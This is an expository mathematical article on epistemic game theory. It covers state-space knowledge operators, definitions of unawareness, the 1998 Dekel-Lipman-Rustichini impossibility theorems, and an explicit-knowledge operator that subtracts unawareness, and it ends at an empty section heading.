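# Knowledge operators that subtract unawareness, and whether they make the standard state-space model consistent

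## The standard model of knowledge and unawareness

Epistemic game theory studies what the players of a game know and believe about the world and about one another. It represents knowledge with the standard state-space model, which consists of a set of ways the world might be and a rule specifying which of them a person can exclude. The model handles ordinary ignorance well. Someone who does not know whether it is raining has both possibilities in mind and cannot tell which one holds.

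Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and ordinary ignorance as a lack of information. An unaware person may never have thought about the matter at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, but nobody asked, and the possibility of such a disease never occurred to her. Economists care about such cases because people cannot write contracts about contingencies they do not foresee.

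The same 1998 paper proved that, under three plausible axioms on unawareness, the state-space model allows no unawareness. One response keeps the model but redefines knowledge so that the agent does not know anything she is unaware of. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, proposed an operator of this kind. Whether this works depends on small details of the standard definitions, especially a property called necessitation.

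### States, events and knowledge

Let Ω be a finite set of states. Each state specifies every relevant fact, and exactly one is true. An event is any subset of Ω. For example, the event "it is raining" is the set of states in which it rains. The complement of an event E, written ¬E, is the event that E does not happen.

The possibility correspondence P describes the agent's information. For each state ω it gives the set P(ω) of states that she considers possible when ω is the true one. She knows E at ω if E holds in every state she considers possible there. Collecting the states where this happens gives the standard knowledge operator:

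K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

K(E) is itself an event, so K can apply to it again. K(K(E)) is the event that she knows that she knows E, and K(¬K(E)), or K¬K(E) for short, is the event that she knows that she does not know E.

Suppose Ann works in a top-floor room without windows, and the weather is sun, rain or snow. She can hear rain on the roof, but not sun or snow. Then P(rain) = {rain}, while P(sun) = P(snow) = {sun, snow}. Take the event "something is falling from the sky", {rain, snow}. Ann knows this event only when it rains, so K({rain, snow}) = {rain}. On a snowy day the event is true and she does not know it. But she knows that she does not know it, because she hears no rain and can tell that the state is sun or snow, and she does not know the event in either state.

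### What each property requires of P

Five properties of K come up throughout the literature. Each either holds for every P or corresponds to a condition on P.

| Property | Statement | Condition on P |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | none |
| Monotonicity | if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F) | none |
| Truth | K(E) ⊆ E | ω ∈ P(ω) |
| Positive introspection | K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)) | if ω′ ∈ P(ω) then P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω) |
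| Negative introspection | ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) | if ω′ ∈ P(ω) then P(ω) ⊆ P(ω′) |

Necessitation needs no assumption, because P(ω) is a set of states and so lies inside Ω. The agent therefore always knows any event that is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not", whether or not she has thought of it. Monotonicity follows almost as directly, because if P(ω) lies inside E and E lies inside F, then P(ω) lies inside F.

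The other three properties need further assumptions. Truth holds if the agent never excludes the true state, a condition that Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, calls nondelusion. Positive introspection holds if, in any state ω′ that she considers possible at ω, she would consider possible only states already in P(ω). If she knows E at ω, all of those states lie in E, so she would know E at ω′ too. Since she would know E in every state she considers possible, she knows that she knows E.

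For negative introspection, suppose she does not know E at ω because P(ω) contains some state z outside E. By the condition, z is also in P(ω′) for every ω′ she considers possible at ω, so she does not know E in any of those states. Therefore, at ω, she knows that she does not know E.

This last property is the contested one. Dekel and colleagues describe a man who has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. It is natural to say that he does not know about the prohibition, but absurd to say that he knows he does not know. Pires (2021), in *Do I Know Ω?*, finds that the axiom combines two assumptions, one about the agent's ability to introspect and one about her awareness of every proposition. The second is needed because introspection cannot reveal ignorance of something she has never conceived.

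Conversely, an operator K on events can be derived from some P exactly when K satisfies necessitation, monotonicity and the conjunction property K(E) ∩ K(F) = K(E ∩ F). Conjunction already implies monotonicity, because if E ⊆ F then E ∩ F = E, so K(E) = K(E) ∩ K(F) ⊆ K(F). *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?* (Hammond 1996) gives a full proof of the equivalence. For finite Ω, let P(ω) be the intersection of all the events the agent knows at ω. There is at least one such event, because she knows Ω by necessitation. She knows P(ω) by conjunction, and every event that contains it by monotonicity. She knows no other event, because every event she knows contains P(ω). So she knows E at ω exactly when P(ω) ⊆ E. If Ω is infinite, the conjunction property must also hold for infinite families of events.

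Dekel and Gul note in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that this construction can produce an empty P(ω). An agent who considers no state possible knows every event, including the impossible event ∅, because the empty set is a subset of every event. A further axiom, K(∅) = ∅, excludes this case.

The equivalence implies that if a new knowledge operator fails necessitation, even at a single state, no possibility correspondence generates it. The operator then cannot mean "she knows what holds in every state she considers possible" for any choice of P.

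### Partitions, and why Geanakoplos gave them up

If P satisfies truth and negative introspection, it divides Ω into separate cells, and P(ω) is the cell that contains ω. Take any ω′ in P(ω). Negative introspection gives P(ω) ⊆ P(ω′). Truth puts ω in P(ω), and hence in P(ω′), so applying negative introspection again gives P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω). The two sets are therefore equal, and positive introspection also holds. Ann's information has this form, with the cells {rain} and {sun, snow}.

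An agent whose information is a partition is never unaware of anything. Whenever she does not know an event E, she knows that she does not know it, so she is at least aware of E as an open question.

Geanakoplos dropped partitions for a broader reason. His paper, which circulated from 1989 and was published three decades later almost unchanged, is about speculation. Perfectly rational Bayesian agents do not bet against one another in equilibrium merely because their information differs, and he wanted to find out how much faulty reasoning it takes before agents do. He wrote that economic models treat everyone as Sherlock Holmes, when most people are closer to Dr. Watson. They take signals at face value, forget, ignore unpleasant news, often do not notice when nothing happens, and cannot even imagine some states of the world.

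His example of the unnoticed non-event has two states. In state a the ozone layer is disintegrating, and in state b it is not. A disintegrating layer would give off gamma rays, which would surprise scientists and lead them to the cause, so P(a) = {a}. An intact layer gives off none, and nobody thinks to look for the missing rays, so P(b) = {a, b}. Negative introspection fails at b, because a is in P(b) but P(b) is not contained in P(a). At b, a Bayesian who understood P would reason that she would have seen rays in a, and would conclude that the state is b. In general, she would replace P(ω) with the set of states that have the same P as ω, and these sets always form a partition.

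Such errors can be costly. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, an agent can take a bet that wins 1 in state b, which has probability 3/7, and loses 1 in states a and c, which have probability 2/7 each. Her information is P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {b, c}. In a and c she considers two states possible and thinks the winning state, b, is more likely. In b she knows she will win. She therefore always bets, and loses 1/7 on average. An agent with no information would decline the bet.

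It is unclear whether a non-partitional P describes unawareness or only bad inference, since the formalism uses the same P for both. Pires argues that an agent who knows the full state space and still violates negative introspection is partly irrational, because she fails to recognise her own ignorance. To read P(b) = {a, b} as unawareness, one has to suppose that the scientists do not see the model as the modeller does.

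### Defining unawareness by not knowing

The standard definition builds unawareness out of K. An agent is unaware of E if she does not know E, does not know that she does not know E, does not know that she does not know that, and so on without end:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K¬K(E) ∩ …

Awareness A(E) is the complement of U(E). Since Ω is finite, the terms must start repeating, and a few steps are enough to compute U(E). The computation can stop early if any term equals Ω, because the next term is then ¬K(Ω), which is empty by necessitation, so U(E) is empty too.

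An earlier definition stops after two steps. Rustichini and Modica, in *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures*, the 1994 paper that introduced it, begin with two states. In one a certain fact occurs and the subject perceives it; in the other it does not occur. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, restate the definition as follows. A subject is aware of a proposition if she is certain of it or consciously uncertain about it, where conscious uncertainty means not knowing and knowing that one does not know. For events, this makes her unaware of E on the set

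¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).

They combine this with an axiom of symmetry, which says that the subject is aware of a proposition if and only if she is aware of its negation. They show that, given symmetry, if she does not know a proposition and does not know that she does not know it, then the same holds at every later step, so the short definition and the infinite one agree. But symmetry is a strong assumption. Modica and Rustichini had proved in 1994 that adding it to truth, positive introspection and the usual rules of inference implies negative introspection, and with it full awareness. To avoid this, they weakened the rules of inference.

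Without symmetry the two definitions can differ, as they do in the ozone model. The agent fails to know {a}, the event that the ozone layer is disintegrating, only at b. She knows {b} in no state, so ¬K¬K({a}) = Ω. Under the two-step definition she is unaware of {a} at b. Under the infinite definition the next term is ¬K(Ω) = ∅, so she is aware of {a} in every state. A violation of negative introspection therefore does not by itself produce unawareness in the stronger, infinite sense.

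### Watson's model

The usual test case is an example that Dekel and colleagues adapted from Geanakoplos. Sherlock Holmes remarks on the curious incident of the dog that barked and the cat that howled in the night. Watson objects that the dog did not bark and the cat did not howl, and Holmes replies that this is the curious incident. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder would have made the cat howl, so the silence means that there was no intruder.

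Let a be the state with a human intruder, b the state with a dog intruder, and c the state with no intruder. In state a, the dog barks and Watson realises what has happened, so P(a) = {a}. In state b, the cat howls and P(b) = {b}. In state c, there is no sound and Watson draws no conclusion from the silence, so P(c) = {a, b, c}. This P satisfies the conditions for truth and positive introspection but fails the condition for negative introspection at c.

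We can find where Watson is unaware of {a} by applying ¬K repeatedly. Since K({a}) = {a}, he does not know {a} in {b, c}. He knows {b, c} only at b, where the howling cat has ruled out a human intruder, so he fails to know that he does not know {a} in {a, c}. Applying ¬K to {a, c} gives {b, c} again, and the terms then alternate between these two sets. Only c is in both, so U({a}) = {c}. The sequence reaches Ω in the ozone model but not here, because this model has a third state and Watson knows at b that no human came. The same method gives the whole table.

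| Event E | In words | K(E) | ¬K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | the impossible event | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a} | a human intruder | {a} | {b, c} | {c} |
| {b} | a dog intruder | {b} | {a, c} | {c} |
| {c} | no intruder | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a, b} | some intruder | {a, b} | {c} | ∅ |
| {a, c} | no dog intruder | {a} | {b, c} | {c} |
| {b, c} | no human intruder | {b} | {a, c} | {c} |
| Ω | the certain event | Ω | ∅ | ∅ |

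Here U happens to be symmetric, since each event has the same entry as its complement. The two-step definition gives the same answers except at {a, b}, the event "some intruder". Watson does not know {a, b} at c, and since he never knows {c}, he never knows that he does not know {a, b}. Under the two-step definition, he is therefore unaware of {a, b} at c. He is not unaware of its negation, {c}, because he always knows that he does not know {c}. Symmetry therefore fails under this definition, and Modica and Rustichini would have to reject this P.

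Dekel and colleagues blame the definition instead. They point out that at c, Watson does know that he does not know that he does not know {a, b}. They grant that this is an odd thing to know, but because it is positive knowledge at some level, they would not call him unaware of the event. The argument is weaker than it looks, because what Watson knows at that third level is just Ω, the event that holds in every state, and he knows it only because K satisfies necessitation. If K did not satisfy necessitation at c, this reason for calling him aware of {a, b} would disappear.

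The table also fits ordinary speech poorly. In the silent state Watson is unaware of "no human intruder" and of "no dog intruder", yet aware of their conjunction, "no intruder". He is unaware of {a} exactly in the event {c}, and U({c}) is empty. So at c he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of it, which one of the three 1998 axioms forbids.

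## The 1998 theorem: why the standard model rules out unawareness

Dekel and colleagues left both the possibility correspondence and the definition of unawareness open, because a different choice of either might keep Watson from being aware of his own unawareness. In their setting, U is any rule that assigns to each event E an event U(E), which they read as the set of states where the agent is unaware of E. K is also any such rule. It need not come from a possibility correspondence, so it need not satisfy necessitation, monotonicity or conjunction. They call the triple (Ω, K, U) a standard state-space model and restrict it only by three axioms that link unawareness to knowledge.

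### The three axioms

Plausibility is the condition that, for every event E,

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).

Under plausibility, an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it. Dekel and colleagues regard this as obviously necessary. If a possibility has never crossed her mind, she can hardly know that it has come about or notice her ignorance of it. The doctor who is asked about AIDS is no counterexample, because the question makes her aware of it. Modica and Rustichini define unawareness as exactly these two levels of not knowing. Plausibility is weaker, because it allows unawareness to require further levels.

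KU introspection is the condition that K(U(E)) = ∅ for every E, meaning that the agent never knows she is unaware of a particular event. Dekel and colleagues split it into two simpler claims. If she knows that she is unaware of E, then she is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) ⊆ U(E). But knowing that she is unaware of E would inform her about E and make her aware of it, so K(U(E)) ⊆ ¬U(E). Since K(U(E)) lies inside both U(E) and its complement, it must be empty.

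Schipper distinguishes this from the ordinary thought that there must be things one has never considered. A person can know in principle that such things exist without being able to name one. KU introspection allows that thought because it restricts only each individual set U(E), and the event "there is something she is unaware of" is the union of all those sets.

AU introspection is the condition that U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), meaning that an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. The reason is easier to see after taking complements, which gives A(U(E)) ⊆ A(E). If the doctor can think "I am unaware of AIDS", then the doctor can also think of AIDS. Dekel and colleagues consider this similar in spirit to KU introspection, but it rules out more, since the unaware agent cannot even have the idea that she is unaware, whereas KU introspection rules out only her knowing it.

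Modica and Rustichini had already shown that their assumptions imply both introspection axioms, so the 1998 result starts from weaker premises. It does not use symmetry, which they needed, or the truth property. All three axioms hold if the agent is aware of everything and never knows the impossible event, since every U(E) is then empty. The remaining question is whether they can hold when some U(E) is nonempty.

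### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose that K and U satisfy the three axioms. Theorem 1 has two parts:

- If K satisfies necessitation, then U(E) = ∅ for every event E.
- If K satisfies monotonicity, then U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for all events E and F.

Both follow from the inclusion U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), which needs nothing beyond the axioms and takes three steps.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | AU introspection |
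| U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) | plausibility, applied to the event U(E) |
| ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) | KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅, so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω |

The doctor is unaware of AIDS, so by AU introspection she is unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of AIDS. But by KU introspection there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of AIDS. So the event "she does not know that she is unaware of AIDS" holds in every state, which makes it Ω, and she does not know it.

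If K satisfies necessitation, the agent knows Ω at every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is a subset of ¬K(Ω), so it is empty too, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

For the half of the theorem that assumes monotonicity, let F be any event. Since F ⊆ Ω, monotonicity gives K(F) ⊆ K(Ω), and taking complements gives ¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(F). Since U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), it follows that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F). So if the agent is unaware of even one event in some state, she knows no event in that state.

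This second half matters more for anyone who hopes to repair the model. Necessitation is the natural property to drop, because it implies that the doctor knows "there is AIDS or there is not" before anyone has conceived of the disease. But monotonicity alone causes a problem nearly as serious. Suppose the doctor does not know Ω today. If she knew that it was Tuesday, she would know Ω, since "it is Tuesday" implies Ω. So she does not know that it is Tuesday, or anything else. A theory in which a doctor who has not thought of AIDS knows nothing is no better an account of unawareness than one in which she has thought of everything.

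A small change to Watson's model produces this. If we keep his operator K but set K(Ω) = {a, b} instead of Ω, necessitation fails in the silent state c, while K stays monotone. Recomputing U by the infinite definition gives U(E) = {c} for all eight events. The three axioms now hold, because Watson never knows {c} and is unaware of {c} at c. But at c he knows nothing and is unaware of everything, even Ω, so he is more like someone unconscious than someone who has overlooked a clue.

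Possibility correspondences generate only operators that satisfy both properties, so the theorem applies to them whether or not they are partitions. Replacing knowledge with belief does not avoid the problem either, because, as Schipper points out, necessitation also holds for the usual notions of probabilistic belief and for belief under ambiguity. For example, an agent with a probability measure on Ω gives Ω probability one in every state.

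### Which axiom Watson's model breaks

Since necessitation holds in Watson's original model and U is not empty there, at least one axiom must fail. Plausibility holds, because the infinite definition includes both of its conditions. KU introspection also holds, because every nonempty U(E) equals {c}, and K({c}) = ∅. AU introspection fails, because U({a}) = {c} while U({c}) = ∅. The proof's first inclusion is therefore false for E = {a}.

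Dekel and colleagues accept that Watson might know that he is unaware of something, but they find it "completely unreasonable" that he should be aware of precisely which event it is. As with {a, b}, he counts as aware of {c} only because he knows Ω by necessitation.

The model still fails if we choose U by hand instead of by the infinite definition. Suppose Watson is unaware of {a} at c and in no other state. AU introspection then requires that he be unaware of {c} at c, so by plausibility he does not know at c that he does not know {c}. But with the standard K, he knows in every state that he does not know {c}.

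Dekel and colleagues report a result of Tim van Zandt that explains why AU introspection fails while KU introspection survives. KU introspection follows from plausibility, monotonicity and a weak form of truth that concerns only the agent's own knowledge, namely KK(E) ⊆ K(E) and K¬K(E) ⊆ ¬K(E). Suppose that she knows U(E). By plausibility and monotonicity, she also knows ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E). Since she knows ¬K¬K(E), weak truth implies that she does not know ¬K(E), which is a contradiction. Any possibility correspondence that satisfies truth therefore satisfies KU introspection whenever its unawareness operator is plausible, so AU introspection is the axiom to give up for anyone who wants to keep the standard K.

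### An operator that escapes the theorem

Under Theorem 1, the only way to keep all three axioms is to abandon both necessitation and monotonicity. In Example 2, Dekel and colleagues show that this is possible by defining an operator, entry by entry, on Watson's three states.

| Event E | In words | K(E), Watson | K(E), Example 2 | U(E), Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | the impossible event | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
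| {a} | a human intruder | {a} | {a} | ∅ |
| {b} | a dog intruder | {b} | {b} | ∅ |
| {c} | no intruder | ∅ | ∅ | {c} |
| {a, b} | some intruder | {a, b} | {a, b} | {c} |
| {a, c} | no dog intruder | {a} | {a, c} | ∅ |
| {b, c} | no human intruder | {b} | {b} | ∅ |
| Ω | the certain event | Ω | {a, b} | ∅ |

They describe K({a, c}) as the only change from Watson's operator, but K(Ω) changes as well, and both changes matter.

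Plausibility needs checking only for the two events with nonempty U, {c} and {a, b}. At c, the agent does not know {c}. The event that she does not know {c} is Ω, and she does not know Ω at c either. She fails to know {a, b} only at c, so the event that she does not know {a, b} is {c}, which she never knows. Both conditions therefore hold at c for both events, and further applications of ¬K only alternate between {c} and Ω, which both contain c. KU introspection holds because K({c}) = K(∅) = ∅. AU introspection holds because U({c}) = {c}, so whenever she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

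Unawareness here is partial. At c the agent is unaware of "no intruder" and of "some intruder", but she knows {a, c}, the event that no dog broke in. Monotonicity would forbid this, since {a, c} ⊆ Ω and she does not know Ω. Truth and positive introspection still hold.

The example is hard to accept as a description of how someone thinks. At c the agent is aware of "a human intruder" and of "a dog intruder" but unaware of "some intruder", which just means one or the other. Watson's original table is odd in the opposite way, since the agent is aware of a conjunction but not of its parts. The example at c shows that the three axioms are consistent with partial unawareness on a standard state space, but it comes with no explanation of how someone could arrive at this pattern of knowledge. Dekel and colleagues themselves say that such an example is difficult to evaluate without a more concrete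 idea of what generates the model.

### From propositions to events

To supply that idea, they start from the propositions that events represent. Let φ be a proposition such as "a human broke in". The model also includes the propositions that φ is false, that the agent knows φ, and that she is unaware of φ, as well as an obvious tautology involving only φ, such as "φ or not φ". Write T(φ) for the set of states in which φ is true. Two assumptions then reduce this model to the standard one.

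The real-states assumption is that, in every state, each proposition is either true or false, and not both. T(not φ) is therefore the complement of T(φ). The obvious tautologies are true in every state, so T(φ or not φ) = Ω.

Event sufficiency is the assumption that whether the agent knows or is aware of φ depends only on the set T(φ). If T(φ) = T(ψ), the agent knows φ in exactly the states where she knows ψ, and is unaware of φ in exactly the states where she is unaware of ψ. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) formulates the same condition by making knowledge and awareness functions of the event that a sentence expresses.

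Given both assumptions, K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows φ, for any φ with T(φ) = E. The choice of φ doesn't matter, by event sufficiency. By the real-states assumption, the states where she does not know φ are the complement of K(E). U(E) is constructed the same way. Dekel and colleagues call a propositional model "standard" when it satisfies both assumptions, which is what the word means in their title.

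"There is flu or there is not" and "there is AIDS or there is not" are both true in every state, so they correspond to the same event, Ω. By event sufficiency, a doctor who knows one of them also knows the other.

### Weak necessitation and Theorem 2

Full necessitation forces the doctor to know tautologies about AIDS. Dekel and colleagues propose a more modest requirement: if she is aware of φ, then she knows the obvious tautology about φ. Whatever else she has failed to consider, it should not prevent her from seeing that flu is either present or absent once she has flu in mind. In the language of events this becomes weak necessitation,

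A(E) ⊆ K(Ω),

because the tautology about φ corresponds to Ω whatever φ is.

The requirement does not cover tautologies about things the agent is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues do not think it is clear whether she knows these. Perhaps she would accept "φ implies φ" as a matter of form without any idea of what φ is, or perhaps the sentence does not belong to her internal language. So instead of assuming that an unaware agent does not know Ω, which would immediately give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), they derive this inclusion from the three axioms.

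Theorem 2 combines weak necessitation with those axioms, and it uses neither necessitation nor monotonicity. For all events E, F and G,

U(E) = U(F) ⊆ ¬K(G).

The three axioms give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), and taking complements in weak necessitation gives ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F). Since E and F are arbitrary, U(E) = ¬K(Ω) for every event E. Plausibility gives U(G) ⊆ ¬K(G), and since U(G) = U(E), it follows that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(G).

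So in each state, the agent either is aware of every event or is unaware of every event and knows nothing. The altered Watson model, with K(Ω) = {a, b}, has this form.

Example 2 avoids the theorem only by violating weak necessitation. The agent is aware of {a} in every state, so A({a}) = Ω, but K(Ω) = {a, b}. At c she is aware that there might have been a human intruder but does not know that there either was one or was not. She even knows at c that no dog broke in, but does not know that a dog either did or did not. This is a serious defect in an example meant to show a coherent kind of partial unawareness.

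Weak necessitation follows from monotonicity if we define unawareness from K, by either the two-step or the infinite definition. An agent is then aware of E in a state only if she knows something there, which may be E itself, that she does not know E, or some later term of the sequence. Under monotonicity, if she knows anything she also knows Ω, so A(E) ⊆ K(Ω). A monotone operator with unawareness defined this way must therefore either violate one of the three axioms or allow unawareness only in states where the agent knows nothing and is aware of nothing.

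The strength of the argument for weak necessitation depends on event sufficiency. It is hard to deny that the doctor knows "there is flu or there is not". The trouble comes in moving from this sentence to Ω, which also represents the tautology about AIDS and every other truth that holds in all states. One of those truths is that she does not know that she is unaware of AIDS. If she is unaware of AIDS, the three axioms imply that she cannot know this truth, while weak necessitation implies that she must.

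### Giving up real states

Either assumption could be blamed for this. Event sufficiency seems less intuitive, but Dekel and colleagues argue that it is at least as natural to drop real states. States in the standard model are both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of AIDS, her descriptions should not mention it, and the proposition "there is AIDS" should be neither true nor false in the states she considers possible. Once states represent her view, event sufficiency becomes reasonable, since she should treat two propositions alike if she sees no difference between them. Necessitation becomes reasonable too, because she takes for granted any proposition that is true in every state she can conceive of.

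Their appendix gives an example with two states, a real state a and a subjective state b. When a is the true state, the agent believes she is in b. Each proposition now corresponds to a pair of sets, the states where it is true and the states where it is false, and some states may be in neither. A proposition she has never conceived of has no truth value at b. If it is true at a, its pair is ({a}, ∅).

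Let φ be such a proposition. The proposition that she is unaware of φ is true at a and undefined at b, so its pair is also ({a}, ∅). The proposition that she knows she is unaware of φ is false at a and undefined at b, so its pair is (∅, {a}). This second proposition is true nowhere, as KU introspection requires, but its negation has the pair ({a}, ∅), not ({a, b}, ∅).

The proof of Theorem 1 breaks down here. In a standard model, the negation of an event that holds in no state is Ω, which an agent with necessitation must know. In this model, the negation is true only at a, so it differs from the proposition that is true in both states. The agent knows that proposition but not the negation. The model satisfies all three axioms, along with close analogues of necessitation, weak necessitation and monotonicity.

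Dekel and colleagues use the example to show the limits of their negative result, and they leave open whether the example can support a useful theory of decisions. Fritz and Lederman use the distinction between kinds of states to object to the theorem itself, arguing that the reasons for the three axioms support imposing them only at real states.

Defining a new knowledge operator on the original Ω leaves both assumptions in place. Whether the agent knows something still depends only on the event, and the states where she doesn't know it are still the complement of the states where she does. Both theorems therefore apply to the new operator as they do to K. If it satisfies the three axioms, and in some state the agent is unaware of one event and knows another, it must violate both monotonicity and weak necessitation.

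## Explicit knowledge: what is known minus what the agent is unaware of

Dekel and colleagues built Example 2 by hand, but a general method for allowing unawareness already existed. It starts with the standard knowledge operator and removes, in each state, whatever the agent is unaware of there. Fagin and Halpern introduced the method in a 1985 conference paper, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, and published the full version under the same title in 1988.

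Fagin and Halpern wanted to solve the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard model an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she knows, which no real person or machine does. One of their solutions assumes that a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo restate the model with the usual states and possibility correspondence, plus a list for each state of the sentences the agent is aware of there. She implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and she explicitly knows it if she is also aware of it. Implicit knowledge is therefore knowledge in the standard model, and explicit knowledge is what remains after removing the sentences she is unaware of.

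The list can contain any sentences, so awareness can have several meanings. A sentence might be on the list because the agent is familiar with the concepts in it, or because she can work out within a certain time whether it is true. If unawareness means lack of conception, two restrictions are natural. First, the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Someone who is aware of "there will be a lawsuit" is therefore also aware of "there will be no lawsuit" and "I do not know whether there will be a lawsuit". Second, her list is the same in all the states she considers possible, so she implicitly knows what she is aware of.

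The handbook chapter *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) illustrates the model with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit, which would lower the share value by $20, but not of a possible innovation, which would raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. There are four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation, and neither person has any information about which state holds.

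"There will be a lawsuit or there will not" and "there will be an innovation or there will not" are both true in all four states, so the owner implicitly knows both. She explicitly knows only the first, because she is unaware of the innovation. She also explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, because that sentence mentions nothing she is unaware of. "I am unaware of the innovation" is true in all four states too, so she implicitly knows it, but she does not explicitly know it because it mentions the innovation.

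All three of the 1998 axioms have counterparts for sentences, and these hold here. The owner does not explicitly know that there will be an innovation, or that she does not know this, because both sentences mention the innovation. For the same reason, she never explicitly knows that she is unaware of it, and she is unaware of being unaware of it. The counterpart of weak necessitation also holds, because if she is aware of a sentence, she explicitly knows the obvious tautology about it.

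Nevertheless, she knows some things and is unaware of others. Theorem 2 of the 1998 paper rules out this combination for events, but it doesn't apply here because event sufficiency fails. The two tautologies correspond to the same event, Ω, yet she is aware of only one of them.

### Subtracting unawareness from events

To use the same idea on events, we keep the standard operator K and let U be any rule that assigns to each event E the states where the agent is unaware of E. U is now a separate ingredient of the model, and we do not compute it from K. Explicit knowledge of an event is then

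X(E) = K(E) ∩ A(E) = K(E) \ U(E),

where the backslash means that we remove the states in U(E) from K(E). Schipper suggested a hybrid of this sort, which would replace Fagin and Halpern's list of sentences with a list of events, and wrote in 2014 that he knew of nobody who had explored it.

Since X(E) lies inside K(E), X satisfies truth whenever K does. The other properties of X depend on U.

| Property of X | When it holds |
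|---|---|
| Truth: X(E) ⊆ E | whenever K satisfies truth |
| Necessitation: X(Ω) = Ω | only if she is aware of Ω in every state |
| Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F then X(E) ⊆ X(F) | if she is aware of F wherever she explicitly knows E |
| Positive introspection: X(E) ⊆ X(X(E)) | if K satisfies it and, wherever she explicitly knows E, she implicitly knows that she is aware of E and is aware of X(E) |
| Negative introspection where she is aware of E: A(E) ∩ ¬X(E) ⊆ X(¬X(E)) | if K satisfies negative introspection and awareness of E brings awareness of ¬X(E) |

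Since K(Ω) = Ω, X(Ω) = A(Ω), so explicit knowledge satisfies necessitation exactly when the agent is aware of Ω in every state. Monotonicity can fail because, if she explicitly knows E and E ⊆ F, she implicitly knows F but may be unaware of it.

For positive introspection, the definition and the conjunction property of K give

X(X(E)) = K(K(E)) ∩ K(A(E)) ∩ A(X(E)).

To explicitly know that she explicitly knows E, an agent must implicitly know that she implicitly knows E, implicitly know that she is aware of E, and be aware of the event that she explicitly knows E. If she cannot tell two states apart and is aware of E in only one of them, then in that state she may explicitly know E without explicitly knowing that she does. Fagin and Halpern exclude this case by requiring that the list of events she is aware of be the same in all the states she considers possible.

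For negative introspection, if the agent is aware of E but does not explicitly know it, then she does not implicitly know it either. If K satisfies negative introspection, she implicitly knows that she does not implicitly know E, and hence that she does not explicitly know it. She knows this explicitly if she is also aware of the event that she does not explicitly know E. Full negative introspection would also apply at states where she is unaware of E, and there it would contradict plausibility.

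The restriction on lists also affects the axioms. If K satisfies truth and she implicitly knows what she is aware and unaware of, then K(U(E)) = U(E), so

X(U(E)) = U(E) ∩ A(U(E)).

This set is empty exactly when U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), so KU introspection and AU introspection are equivalent for such an agent. In Watson's model, by contrast, KU introspection holds and AU introspection fails.

### The limit on any subtraction

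By the proof of Theorem 1, the three axioms give U(E) ⊆ ¬X(Ω). Since X(Ω) = A(Ω), its complement is U(Ω). So, for every event E,

U(E) ⊆ U(Ω).

An agent who is unaware of even one event in a state is therefore unaware of Ω there. If we add weak necessitation, the inclusion U(E) ⊆ U(Ω) becomes an equality, and partial unawareness is impossible, as in Theorem 2.

This argument uses only the necessitation property of K, so the limit applies to any operator that subtracts unawareness from a notion of implicit knowledge under which the agent always knows Ω. Partial unawareness is possible under the three axioms only if the agent is unaware of the trivial truth while being aware of something else.

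It is not obvious what being unaware of Ω would mean. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) distinguishes awareness of events from awareness of sentences, and uses this to question the three axioms. The distinction matters when we turn the owner's list of sentences into a list of events. Let a be the state with both a lawsuit and an innovation, b the state with only a lawsuit, c the state with only an innovation, and d the state with neither.

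We might count her as aware of an event if she is aware of at least one sentence that expresses it. She is then aware of {a, b}, the event that there is a lawsuit, and of its complement {c, d}. She is also aware of Ω, because "there will be a lawsuit or there will not" expresses it, and of ∅, which is expressed by the corresponding contradiction. In every state she is unaware of {a, c}, the innovation, so the event that she is unaware of it is Ω. She explicitly knows Ω, so all three axioms fail, including KU introspection, since she knows that she is unaware of the innovation.

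Or we might count her as aware of an event only if she is aware of every sentence that expresses it. The lawsuit is the same event as "there will be a lawsuit, and there will be an innovation or there will not", and she is unaware of that sentence. Every event can be expressed by a sentence that mentions the innovation in this way, so she would be unaware of every event and explicitly know nothing.

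### An agent who is aware of two events

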